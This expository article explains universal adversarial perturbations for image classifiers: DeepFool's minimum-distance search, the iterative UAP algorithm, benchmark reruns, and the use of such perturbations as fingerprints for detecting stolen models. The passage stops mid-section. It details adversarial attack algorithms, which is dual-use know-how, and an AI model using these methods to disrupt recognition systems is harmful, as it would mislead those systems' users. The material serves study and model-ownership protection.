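# Universal adversarial perturbations: how minimum-distance search finds them, and how well they serve as model fingerprints

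## Classifiers, decision boundaries and model fingerprints

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a small, fixed pattern that changes the label a neural network gives to most images it is added to. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such patterns exist for the leading image-recognition networks of the time and gave a method for computing them. The finding was at first a computer security concern, because an attacker could use a single pattern to disrupt a recognition system on nearly every input. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead used the patterns to recognise stolen copies of a network by how the copies' outputs change when the pattern is present. Both uses depend on where a network's output switches from one label to another.

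### Scores, labels and the boundary between them

An image classifier takes an image and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score becomes the label. A network with three classes might give a photograph 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "fox" and 0.05 for "dog", so the label is "cat".

For the computer an image is a list of numbers, three per pixel, usually between 0 and 255. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Change the numbers gradually and the scores change gradually too, until at some point "fox" catches up with "cat" and the label flips. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs at which the predicted label changes from one class to another. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *IPGuard*, define it as the set of inputs x at which two classes tie for the top score:

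$$\{x : g_i(x) = g_j(x) \ge \max_{t \ne i,j} g_t(x) \ \text{ for some } i \ne j\}$$

Here g_i(x) is the score of class i. The inequality excludes ties between lower-scoring classes, which don't affect the label. For example, if "fox" and "dog" both score 0.10 and "cat" scores 0.80, the label is still "cat". The boundary divides the space of possible images into regions with one label each. It takes up so little of that space that randomly drawn images would practically never land on it, so finding a point on it requires a search.

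### How large a perturbation is, and how many images it serves

A perturbation is a list of numbers, one to add to each entry of the image. Its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the entries.

The l2 and l-infinity norms can give very different measures of how small a pattern is. A pattern that moves all 150,528 numbers by 10 has an l-infinity norm of only 10, but its l2 norm is about 3,880. A pattern that moves only one number, by 200, has a norm of 200 on both measures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their main experiments twice, once with an l2 limit of 2,000 and once with an l-infinity limit of 10. The first pattern would exceed only the l2 limit, and the second only the l-infinity limit. The images had average l2 and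 l-infinity norms of about 50,000 and 250, so each limit is about 4% of the average image norm, a change that viewers hardly notice.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model misclassify it or otherwise misbehave. Most methods compute a new perturbation for each image. The minimum perturbation is the smallest one that changes the model's classification, and it moves the image just across the nearest part of the decision boundary. An algorithm called DeepFool approximates it, using full knowledge of the network.

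With a universal perturbation the computing happens once. After that anyone can disturb a new image by plain addition, with no access to the network's inner workings. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ask two things of the pattern v:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The first condition caps the perturbation's size at ξ under the chosen norm. In the second, k̂(x) is the label the network gives to image x, and the probability is the fooling rate, the share of natural images whose label the perturbation changes. The fooling rate does not depend on the correct label, so an image that the network misclassified from the start still counts if its label changes.

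It was not obvious that any small pattern could do this, because the nearest boundary to a photograph of a cat might lie in a very different direction from the nearest boundary to a photograph of a lorry. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the existence of a common direction as evidence that distant parts of the boundary have similar geometry. Peng and colleagues built on that interpretation, reasoning that a universal perturbation should reflect something about the boundary as a whole, and not just the part near one image, as a perturbation made for that image does.

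### Why an owner would want a fingerprint

A good model takes data, computing power and skilled people to train, but it is easy to copy. An insider can sell the file, or an intruder can break into the machine that holds it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from 2024, both involving models far larger than the classifiers discussed here. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a language model, Miqu, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. In the second case, a team released Llama3-V without crediting the open model they had based it on, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, and withdrew it after public scrutiny.

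In both cases, anyone could examine the copied model. Fingerprinting research mostly assumes a harder situation. In *LiteGuard*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who steals a model, alters it without spoiling its performance, and offers it to clients through an application programming interface (API). A client sends an input and receives an output, perhaps only a label, but can't see the network's structure or its weights, the numbers set by training. The owner of the original model can query the service like any other client and has to judge from the outputs whether the model is a copy.

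In Cao and colleagues' procedure, an owner who wants to recognise copies of a model (the protected model) picks 100 test inputs near its decision boundary and records its label for each. Those inputs and labels are the fingerprint. The owner then sends the same inputs to the suspect service and counts how many labels agree. If the share that agree, called the matching rate, reaches a threshold, the suspect is probably a copy. Cao and colleagues treat a match as grounds for collecting other evidence and perhaps going to court, which seems appropriate.

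In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add an intermediate step in which the owner registers the model, its fingerprint and a timestamp with a trusted third party. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could wait for a rival's model to appear and then produce test inputs to fit it. The researchers concede that no mature legal provisions for such a registry exist yet.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

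An owner can also watermark a classifier by training it to give chosen labels to a few unusual images, or by writing a signal into its weights. The owner later checks a suspect model for that mark. Fingerprinting instead uses properties the finished model already has, without changing it.

Watermarking can lower a model's accuracy. Cao and colleagues cite a scheme that took 0.5% off the accuracy of a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, while embedding only 20 marked images. An owner also can't watermark an old model that can no longer be retrained. But fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, offers no theoretical guarantee about false alarms, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Queries, Representation & Detection*. If an owner assigns random labels from ten classes to 20 marked images, the chance that an unrelated model matches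 all of them is one in 10 to the power 20. By contrast, the labels in a fingerprint are whatever the protected model produces, and a second model that learned from similar data may well produce the same ones. How often that happens can only be measured by experiment.

The literature uses the term "fingerprint" inconsistently. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that planting a trigger that sets off a specific response was called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. They reserve "fingerprint" for methods that do not modify the model. Xu and colleagues also use the word for planted marks, but note that it once referred only to non-invasive methods. Universal perturbations are fingerprints in the narrow sense, because computing one does not change the model.

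### Derived and independent models

A derived model is either a modified copy of the protected model or a new network trained on its outputs. Papers often call such models pirated. An independent model is trained without access to the protected model. Peng and colleagues call an independent model homologous when its training data match those of the protected model.

Whether a model is independent depends on its origin, so two independent models can behave very much alike. Cao and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same architecture as their protected model and on the same data, CIFAR-10 (60,000 small images in ten classes), changing only the random starting weights. The protected model classified 91% of test images correctly, and the 50 others 91% to 92%. All 50 count as independent, because training from different starting weights can produce different final weights, and because two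 honest developers who use the same public data should each own their result. Models this similar are the hard cases for a fingerprint. A benchmark is easier if its independent models were trained on entirely different data, a practice that Godinot and colleagues mention.

A fingerprint therefore needs uniqueness, meaning that independent models do not match it, and stability, meaning that derived models still match it after modification. Most papers call stability "robustness", which can be confused with a network's resistance to adversarial examples.

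Stability or uniqueness alone is trivial to obtain. Any competent classifier labels a clear photograph of a cat "cat", however much the classifier has been altered, so the photograph is perfectly stable as a fingerprint but not unique. Shao and colleagues exploited this by crafting unusually easy inputs on which unrelated models respond alike, which a dishonest developer could register as fingerprints and use to claim other people's work. Uniqueness therefore protects third parties as well as the owner's credibility.

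### What people do to a copied model

Some changes start from the stolen weights. Fine-tuning continues training on the old data or new data, and may adjust every layer of the network or only the last. Pruning deletes the weights or units that matter least, often those with the smallest magnitudes, and is usually followed by retraining to recover lost accuracy. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 8 instead of 32, which changes every weight slightly.

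Knowledge distillation trains a new network, often of a different shape, to reproduce the outputs of the copied one, so that none of the old weights survive. Model extraction does much the same from outside. The attacker never holds the model, but sends it many inputs, collects the labels and trains a network on them, and may repeat this until the imitation performs well enough. (NIST uses the term more broadly, for any attack that recovers details of a model's architecture or weights.)

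Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data, and it tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images to some extent. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) single it out in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* as a threat to fingerprints made from adversarial examples, because it trains the network on the kind of input that the owner's test relies on.

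Several of these changes are routine engineering. A thief may prune a model just to fit it on a phone, not to evade detection, so Liu and colleagues separate ordinary adaptation from deliberate attempts to remove the evidence.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an owner tests a fingerprint of 100 inputs on ten derived and ten independent models. The derived models match on 98, 95, 93, 90, 86, 81, 74, 66, 52 and 38 inputs, and the independent models match on 70, 58, 45, 41, 36, 33, 30, 27, 22 and 15. The owner chooses a threshold number of matches and flags every model that reaches it. The true positive rate is the share of derived models flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of independent models flagged.

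| Threshold | Derived models flagged | Independent models flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 7 | 0 | 70% | 0% |
| 60 | 8 | 1 | 80% | 10% |
| 50 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 20% |
| 38 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model. Ten models of each kind make 100 pairs, and the derived model scores higher in 93 of them, so the AUC is 0.93. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

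A fingerprint with an AUC of 0.93 can still cast suspicion on many innocent services. If ten of 1,000 services run derived models, an owner who sets the threshold at 60 catches eight of the ten and wrongly suspects 99 of the other 990. Because false accusations are so harmful, Godinot and colleagues report the true positive rate at a false positive rate below 5%. In the example, only a threshold with no false positives meets that limit, and the true positive rate is then 70%. Ten independent models are too few to measure a 5% rate, since a single mistake already makes 10%. Some published tests are this small. On ImageNet, Cao and colleagues had ten models of each kind. The AUC also depends on which derived models the tester includes, as a set full of lightly pruned copies will raise the AUC of a fingerprint that distillation would defeat.

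The best-known way to build a universal perturbation adds up minimum perturbations, each just large enough to move an image across the protected model's decision boundary. The resulting pattern is a useful fingerprint only if it distinguishes that model from other networks trained on the same data, which may have similar boundaries, and still identifies the model after fine-tuning, pruning or distillation has moved the boundary.

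## The smallest change that alters one label

For an image x and a network that gives it the label k̂(x), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the length of the minimum perturbation as

$$\Delta(x;\hat{k}) = \min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \ne \hat{k}(x)$$

This length is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) prove that the minimum perturbation must end on the boundary. If it carried the image past the boundary, a shorter step in the same direction would already have reached a tie between two classes, because scores change continuously, so the longer step could not have been the smallest. The label is undefined at an exact tie, so in practice a perturbation has to go a tiny distance further.

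A formula gives the smallest change that alters a linear classifier's label, but nobody has one for neural networks. For a neural network, DeepFool instead solves the linear problem several times in a row.

### Two classes and a straight boundary

Suppose a classifier computes a single score for an image x, f(x) = w·x + b, and chooses between two labels by the score's sign. The vector w holds one weight for each number in the image, w·x is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The boundary between the labels is the set of points where f(x) = 0, which is a straight line if the image has two numbers and a flat surface called a hyperplane if it has more.

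A perturbation r reaches the boundary if w·r = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·r is never larger in absolute value than ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, so r must have a length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. Only a perturbation that runs parallel to w achieves this length. Setting r = cw and solving for c gives

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the image consists of two numbers, x = (3, 4), then the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖₂² is 25. So r = −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. The direction of r comes from w, which equals x here only by coincidence. The new point is (0.6, 0.8), and its score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. Changing only the second number would take a step of 5, and changing only the first would take a step of about 6.67.

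Under the l-infinity norm, the smallest perturbation instead moves every number by the same amount, |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, this amount is 20/7, or about 2.86. The largest entry of r falls from 3.2 to 2.86, but the l2 length of r rises from 4 to 4.04.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, a linear classifier has a score g_k(x) and a weight vector w_k for each class k. The images labelled "cat" then fill a region with flat faces, each of which is part of the boundary between "cat" and one rival class. The minimum perturbation goes straight to the nearest face. To find that face, divide each rival's score deficit by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors:

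$$\hat{l} = \arg\min_{k \ne \hat{k}(x)} \frac{|g_k(x) - g_{\hat{k}(x)}(x)|}{\|w_k - w_{\hat{k}(x)}\|_2}$$

The nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose "cat" leads "fox" by 2 points and "dog" by 3, and the weight differences have lengths 0.5 and 1.5. The distances are then 2/0.5 = 4 to "fox" and 3/1.5 = 2 to "dog". The label will change to "dog", because the gap between "cat" and "dog" closes three times as fast per unit of distance as the gap between "cat" and "fox". The two-class formula gives the perturbation, with f replaced by the difference between the two scores and w by the difference between the weight vectors.

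### Repeating the step on a curved boundary

The scores of a neural network are not linear, but close to any given image they are nearly so. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes as each number in the image changes, and it plays the part of the weight vector. DeepFool uses it as follows:

1. Compute all the scores and their gradients at the current point, which at the start is the original image.
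2. Treat the network as a linear classifier with those scores and gradients, and find the nearest face by the rule above.
3. Move to that face.
4. If the label is still the original one, go back to the first step.
5. Add up all the moves and multiply the total by 1 + η, where η is a small overshoot. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used η = 0.02.

An example shows why the overshoot is necessary. Suppose a two-class network has the score f(x, y) = xy − 1, so its boundary is the curve xy = 1, and the search starts at (3, 1). The gradient at (x, y) is (y, x).

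| Point | Score | Gradient | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | (1, 3) | (−0.2, −0.6) |
| (2.8, 0.4) | 0.12 | (0.4, 2.8) | (−0.006, −0.042) |
| (2.794, 0.358) | 0.00025 | | |

The score shrinks quickly but never becomes negative, however often the loop runs, because each move ends slightly short of this particular curve. The two moves add up to (−0.206, −0.642), a perturbation of length 0.674. Multiplying it by 1.02 brings the point to about (2.790, 0.345), where the score is −0.037 and the label has changed.

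With two classes, the loop is a form of Newton's method, the standard technique for finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method converges fast when the function is smooth, and DeepFool usually needs about three rounds. According to Brau and colleagues, DeepFool takes 2CK forward and backward passes through the network for C classes and K rounds, so ten classes and three rounds take 60 passes.

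### What "minimum" does and does not mean

In the example, the boundary point nearest to (3, 1) is about (2.923, 0.342), at a distance of 0.662. DeepFool's perturbation is 2% longer than this distance before the overshoot and 4% longer after it. The first move followed the gradient at the starting point, but that direction is not quite perpendicular to the boundary where the search ends, and the later rounds do not correct the error.

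Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy because each move is the shortest from the current point to an approximate boundary, though the sum of the moves need not be the shortest route from the original image. They don't guarantee that the result is optimal, but they observe that the perturbations are very small in practice. Brau and colleagues add that the loop ends as soon as it reaches any region with another label, so it ensures only that the perturbation changes the label. They also show that the result should be good if the image is close to the boundary and the boundary bends gently, because the gradient at the image then points in nearly the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point. Further away, the two directions can differ a lot.

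*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) proves that with two classes the loop converges to a point on the boundary if the score is smooth enough, its gradient never gets too small and the image starts close enough to the boundary. The proof does not show that this is the nearest such point.

The definition also doesn't require pixel values to be whole numbers between 0 and 255, as they are in an ordinary image file. The solution to the minimisation problem is therefore a lower bound on the change that a real image file would need.

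A minimum perturbation is designed to only just change the label. The network gives the original class and the new one almost equal scores on the perturbed input, and the overshoot adds only 2% to the perturbation's length. A small change to the network can therefore reverse the result, which is important for fingerprinting.

### The experiments of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had introduced shortly before. That method takes a single step, moving every number in the image up or down by the same amount ε, in whichever direction increases the network's training error. They tested small networks for MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and two larger ones, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, for ImageNet. The table gives the average l2 length of the perturbation as a percentage of the length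 of the image, and the time to compute one perturbation.

| Network | DeepFool, size | Fast gradient sign, size | DeepFool, time | Fast gradient sign, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 20% | 100% | 110 ms | 20 ms |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 11% | 39% | 50 ms | 10 ms |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 2.3% | 12% | 1,100 ms | 180 ms |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 3.0% | 13% | 220 ms | 50 ms |
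| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.27% | 3.5% | 510 ms | 50 ms |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.19% | 4.7% | 800 ms | 80 ms |

DeepFool took four to ten times as long, and its perturbations were between 3.5 and 25 times smaller. (The ImageNet times come from a graphics card and the others from a 2015 laptop.) On the four smaller networks, an optimisation method published by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014 found perturbations 4% to 30% larger than DeepFool's and took more than 30 times as long as DeepFool to find them.

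The comparison somewhat overstates DeepFool's advantage. The fast gradient sign method used one value of ε for all images, the smallest that changed the labels of 90% of them, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed. DeepFool fitted its perturbation to each image. The l2 norm also puts the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage, because that method changes every pixel by the same amount. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the test on the four smaller networks using the l-infinity norm and a version of DeepFool adapted to it, the advantage shrank to a factor of between 1.9 and 3.

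The universal perturbations described earlier, which changed the labels of most ImageNet images, had a limit of about 4% of the average image norm. Changing one image's label took a perturbation about 15 to 20 times smaller than that limit. For an image of 150,528 numbers with an l2 norm of 50,000, a perturbation of 0.27% has a norm of 135, or a typical change of about 0.35 per number on the 0-to-255 scale. Rounding to whole numbers erases any change below 0.5, so saving the result as an ordinary image file would remove much of the perturbation.

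### How close DeepFool comes to the true minimum

In 2015, results could be compared only with other approximations because the true minimum was not available. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) shows why exact answers are hard to get. It proves that, for networks built from the common ReLU unit (which replaces negative values with zero), deciding whether any perturbation below a given size changes the label is NP-complete. This means no known method solves every such problem in a time that stays manageable as the network grows.

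For very small networks, an exact solver can still find the minimum distance. Marro and Lombardi trained 18 networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters and ran a solver called MIPVerify on more than 2,200 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, measuring distance by the l-infinity norm. This took about 45,000 processor-core hours. They excluded the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver could not confirm that its answer was optimal. In the rest, DeepFool's distance was on average 22% above the true minimum on MNIST and 6% above it on CIFAR-10, where no other single attack did better. The fast gradient sign method, this time with a search for the best ε for each image, gave distances that were on average 44% above the minimum on MNIST and 32% above it on CIFAR-10.

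These are good results for a method that needs so few steps, but the test conditions favoured it. Marro and Lombardi reduced the overshoot to 0.00001 and had the algorithm return the closest successful point it found. The networks also had only one or two hidden layers, and the undefended ones labelled just 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

DeepFool does much worse on larger networks. Under the l2 norm, every truly minimal perturbation ends on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, including one of DeepFool's inventors, tested whether DeepFool's perturbations have these two properties.

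To test whether DeepFool's perturbations were longer than necessary, they gradually shortened each one and measured the fooling rate. Shortening a true minimum even slightly should restore the original label. On a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, the fooling rate dropped sharply only when the perturbations were about 90% of their original length, so DeepFool typically overshot even in its own direction.

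The angles were further off. The cosine of the angle between a perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary should be 1. It averaged 0.89 on the small LeNet, but 0.14 on the ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a larger network, WRN-28-10. A cosine of 0.14 means an angle of 82 degrees, so those perturbations were almost parallel to the boundary where they crossed it. The difference between LeNet and the other two suggests that Marro and Lombardi's encouraging figures depend heavily on the size of their networks, although the results can't be compared directly because the norms differ.

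Their remedy, SuperDeepFool, adds one operation. After DeepFool reaches the boundary, the algorithm computes the gradient there and keeps only the part of the total perturbation parallel to it. If the label has gone back to the original, the algorithm repeats from the new point. In the xy = 1 example, one correction shortens the perturbation from 0.674 to 0.663, almost exactly the minimum, and the label stays changed, so no repeat is needed. The next table gives the median l2 length of the perturbations, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the average number of gradient computations per image.

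| Network | DeepFool, length | SuperDeepFool, length | DeepFool, gradients | SuperDeepFool, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | 0.26 | 0.09 | 14 | 25 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.31 | 0.09 | 23 | 37 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (ImageNet) | 1.36 | 0.80 | 34 | 49 |

On the two ordinary networks, DeepFool's perturbations were about three times as long as necessary. SuperDeepFool's inventors had a stake in that result, but it does not depend on their method, because an unrelated attack called ALMA reached a length of 0.10 on both networks with 100 gradient computations per image.

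In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) provide a broader check by running 102 implementations of 20 attacks under a common limit on computation. They scored each attack over the whole test set by how close it came to the smallest perturbation that any implementation found for each image. An attack that always matched the smallest would score 100%. The score compares areas under curves, so 50% does not mean that an attack's perturbations are twice as large as the smallest ones found. Across five CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool scored 40.6% under the l2 norm, and the best attack, DDN, scored 92.9%.

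DeepFool's scores varied widely around that average. It scored 67.2% on an undefended WRN-28-10, 50% and 27.1% on two adversarially trained networks, and 0.9% on a network whose defence works by making gradients uninformative. DeepFool uses gradients to choose both the direction and the length of each move, so the perturbations it found on that last network were enormous. Excluding that network would raise its average to about 50%, still far below the leading attacks.

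Under the l-infinity norm, the 2015 ranking reversed. DeepFool scored 46.8% and the fast gradient sign method 62.9%, now that a search chose ε separately for each image. Marro and Lombardi had given the fast gradient sign method a similar search and still found DeepFool ahead, so the ranking seems to depend on the networks.

DeepFool results can also depend on the implementation. On the undefended network, the ART library's version scored 47.9%, about 19 points below both the original code and the Foolbox library's version.

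DeepFool's remaining advantage is speed, but that is no longer a strong reason to accept its errors. On the undefended network, the Foolbox version needed about 80 gradient computations per image, while DDN used its full allowance of 1,000 and took about twelve times as long. The saving is considerable when the search has to be repeated over thousands of images, as constructing a universal perturbation may require. On ordinary networks, however, SuperDeepFool found perturbations about a third as long as DeepFool's with less than twice as many gradient computations.

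## Building one perturbation for most images

A universal perturbation has a norm of at most ξ and a fooling rate of at least 1 − δ. With ξ = 10 under the l-infinity norm and δ = 0.2, any pattern that changes no pixel value by more than 10 and changes the predicted labels of at least 80% of images satisfies the definition. It doesn't have to be the smallest such pattern or have the highest fooling rate.

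DeepFool tries to find the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) divides attacks on single images into those that minimise the size of a perturbation that must succeed and those that try to succeed as often as possible within a fixed size. The original algorithm for universal perturbations combines the two approaches, because it runs DeepFool repeatedly to solve a problem with a fixed size limit.

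### The algorithm step by step

Nobody can test a pattern on every natural image, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues work with a sample X of m images and estimate the fooling rate on it:

$$\text{Err}(X_v) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{k}(x_i+v) \ne \hat{k}(x_i)\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 if the pattern v changes the label of image x_i and 0 if it does not. The algorithm then runs as follows:

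1. Start with v = 0, a pattern that changes nothing.
2. Take the next image in the sample and compare the network's labels for x_i and x_i + v. If they differ, v already fools this image, so leave v alone and go on to the next one.
3. If the labels agree, use DeepFool to look for the smallest extra step that changes the label:

$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x_i+v+r) \ne \hat{k}(x_i)$$

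4. Add this step to v.
5. If v now exceeds the size limit, replace it with the nearest vector that respects the limit. This operation is called projection. Under the l2 norm it shrinks the whole vector to length ξ. Under the l-infinity norm it cuts every entry above ξ down to ξ, and raises every entry below −ξ to −ξ.
6. After the last image, compute the fooling rate on the sample. If it has not passed the target, go through the images again.

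DeepFool's search in step 3 starts from x_i + v, the image with the current pattern already added, so each addition accounts for the earlier ones. For comparison, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation for each image separately, summed them and scaled the sum to the permitted length. On the network CaffeNet, with an l2 limit of 2,000, the algorithm's pattern changed 85% of the labels, the scaled sum changed far fewer, and random vectors of the same length changed only 10%. They estimated that a random vector would need a length of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical image.

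The loop is not guaranteed to reach its target, so the version in the ART software library also stops after a maximum number of iterations (*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, 2018). Other versions simplify step 3. For example, the version in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) takes a single linear step for each image instead of running DeepFool to the end, so some images may need several passes.

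### Two images in two orders

Suppose a perturbation has only two entries, v₁ and v₂. It fools image A when v₁ ≥ 1, and image B when 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ ≥ 1. Both boundaries are straight lines at a distance of 1 from the starting point, so the shortest step that fools either image alone has length 1. That step is (1, 0) for A and (0.6, 0.8) for B.

If the algorithm takes A first, v becomes (1, 0). This moves image B 0.6 toward its boundary, leaving it 0.4 short. The shortest way to cover the remaining 0.4 is to add 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32) to v. If the algorithm takes B first, image A is left 0.4 short instead.

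| Order | After the first image | Step for the second | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (1, 0) | (0.24, 0.32) | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.28 |
| B, then A | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 0) | (1, 0.8) | 1.28 |

The shortest vector that fools both images is (1, 0.5), where the two lines cross. Its length is 1.12, so both orders give a result about 15% too long. Each step was the shortest available at the time, but the algorithm never revises the first step after taking the second. The order also determines the final pattern. Starting with A pushes A well past its boundary and leaves B exactly on B's boundary, and starting with B does the reverse.

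A size limit can turn this inefficiency into failure. With an l2 limit of 1.2, the vector (1.24, 0.32) is too long, and projection shrinks it to about (1.16, 0.30). Image B's value drops to 0.937, and B returns to its original label. On the second pass, the algorithm skips A, takes another step for B and shrinks the vector again, leaving B at 0.960. The third pass leaves it at 0.974. The value approaches 1 but never reaches it, even with DeepFool's 2% overshoot, although (1, 0.5) would have fooled both images within the limit. A real run uses thousands of images and a target below 100%, so failing to fool one image won't keep it from finishing. Still, the example shows that a failed run doesn't prove that no suitable pattern exists.

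Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that they were looking for a universal perturbation that is small enough, not the smallest one. The result depends on the order of the images, so they reshuffled the images to get different perturbations for the same network.

### The first results, and attempts to repeat them

The original experiments used 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten for each of the 1,000 classes. The table gives the fooling rates on the 50,000 validation images, which were not used to compute the perturbations.

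| Network | l2 limit of 2,000 | l-infinity limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

These rates were at most 2.4 percentage points below those on the 10,000 images used for the computation, so the perturbations also worked on new images. Which network looks most vulnerable depends on the norm. VGG-16 had the highest rate under the l2 limit but nearly the lowest under the l-infinity limit.

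Three later papers reran the algorithm on 10,000 images with an l-infinity limit of 10 to compare it with their own improvements: *Fast-UAP* (Dai and Shu, 2019), *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), and *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

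| Network | Original | 2019 rerun | 2023 rerun | 2025 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 76.1% | 77.8% | 74.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 87.0% | 74.5% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | not tested | 79.4% | 57.4% |

The results for the two VGG networks agree well, but those for GoogLeNet range from 55% to 87%. The stopping rule may explain part of the difference, because the loop ends as soon as the fooling rate passes its target, so the final rate partly depends on that target. Dai and Shu set the target to 100% and stopped only when the rate no longer rose. The DeepFool implementation may matter too, since implementations can differ by almost 20 points in quality even on single images.

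Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried using only 500 images, fewer than one per class, and reported that the pattern still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. In reruns with 500 images, Liu, Zhong and colleagues changed only 16.6% of GoogLeNet's labels, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues 15.9%. The algorithm can still use a few hundred images to build a pattern that works on others, but the pattern changes far fewer labels than the first report suggested.

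### Where the images end up

With two classes and a straight boundary, no single pattern could change the labels of both cats and dogs, because a pattern that pushes cats towards the dog side also pushes dogs further into it. With 1,000 classes, a pattern can easily avoid this problem by pushing nearly every image towards the same label.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbation for GoogLeNet made the network assign most images to a few dominant labels, although the algorithm is not designed to favor particular labels. They suggested that these labels occupy large regions of image space.

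Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested that idea on VGG-16 in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*. Their pattern changed 97.4% of the labels, and 90.1% of all images were classified as "brain coral". If brain coral filled that much of the space, random noise should often produce that label too. The noise they tried changed 42.7% of the labels, but only 0.1% of the images were classified as brain coral. This refutes a strong version of the suggestion, that the share of images given a label is proportional to the size of the label's region, but the original paper did not claim this.

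Another explanation they offer is that VGG-16 responded mainly to the pattern, with the photograph acting as noise. When they gave the network the pattern alone, its class scores closely matched its average scores for the perturbed photographs.

Different universal perturbations can fail on many of the same images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed five perturbations for VGG-16, each of which left between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 validation images with their original labels. Two of the perturbations failed on 1,282 and 1,307 images, and 1,028 images were in both groups. If the failures were independent, the overlap would be about 34. The images that kept their labels tended to contain strong edges and repetitive patterns.

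### Steps that reinforce each other

Dai and Shu argue that the smallest step is a poor choice for a sum, because the length of a sum depends on the angle between its parts:

$$\|a+b\|_2^2 = \|a\|_2^2 + \|b\|_2^2 + 2\,\|a\|_2\|b\|_2\cos\theta$$

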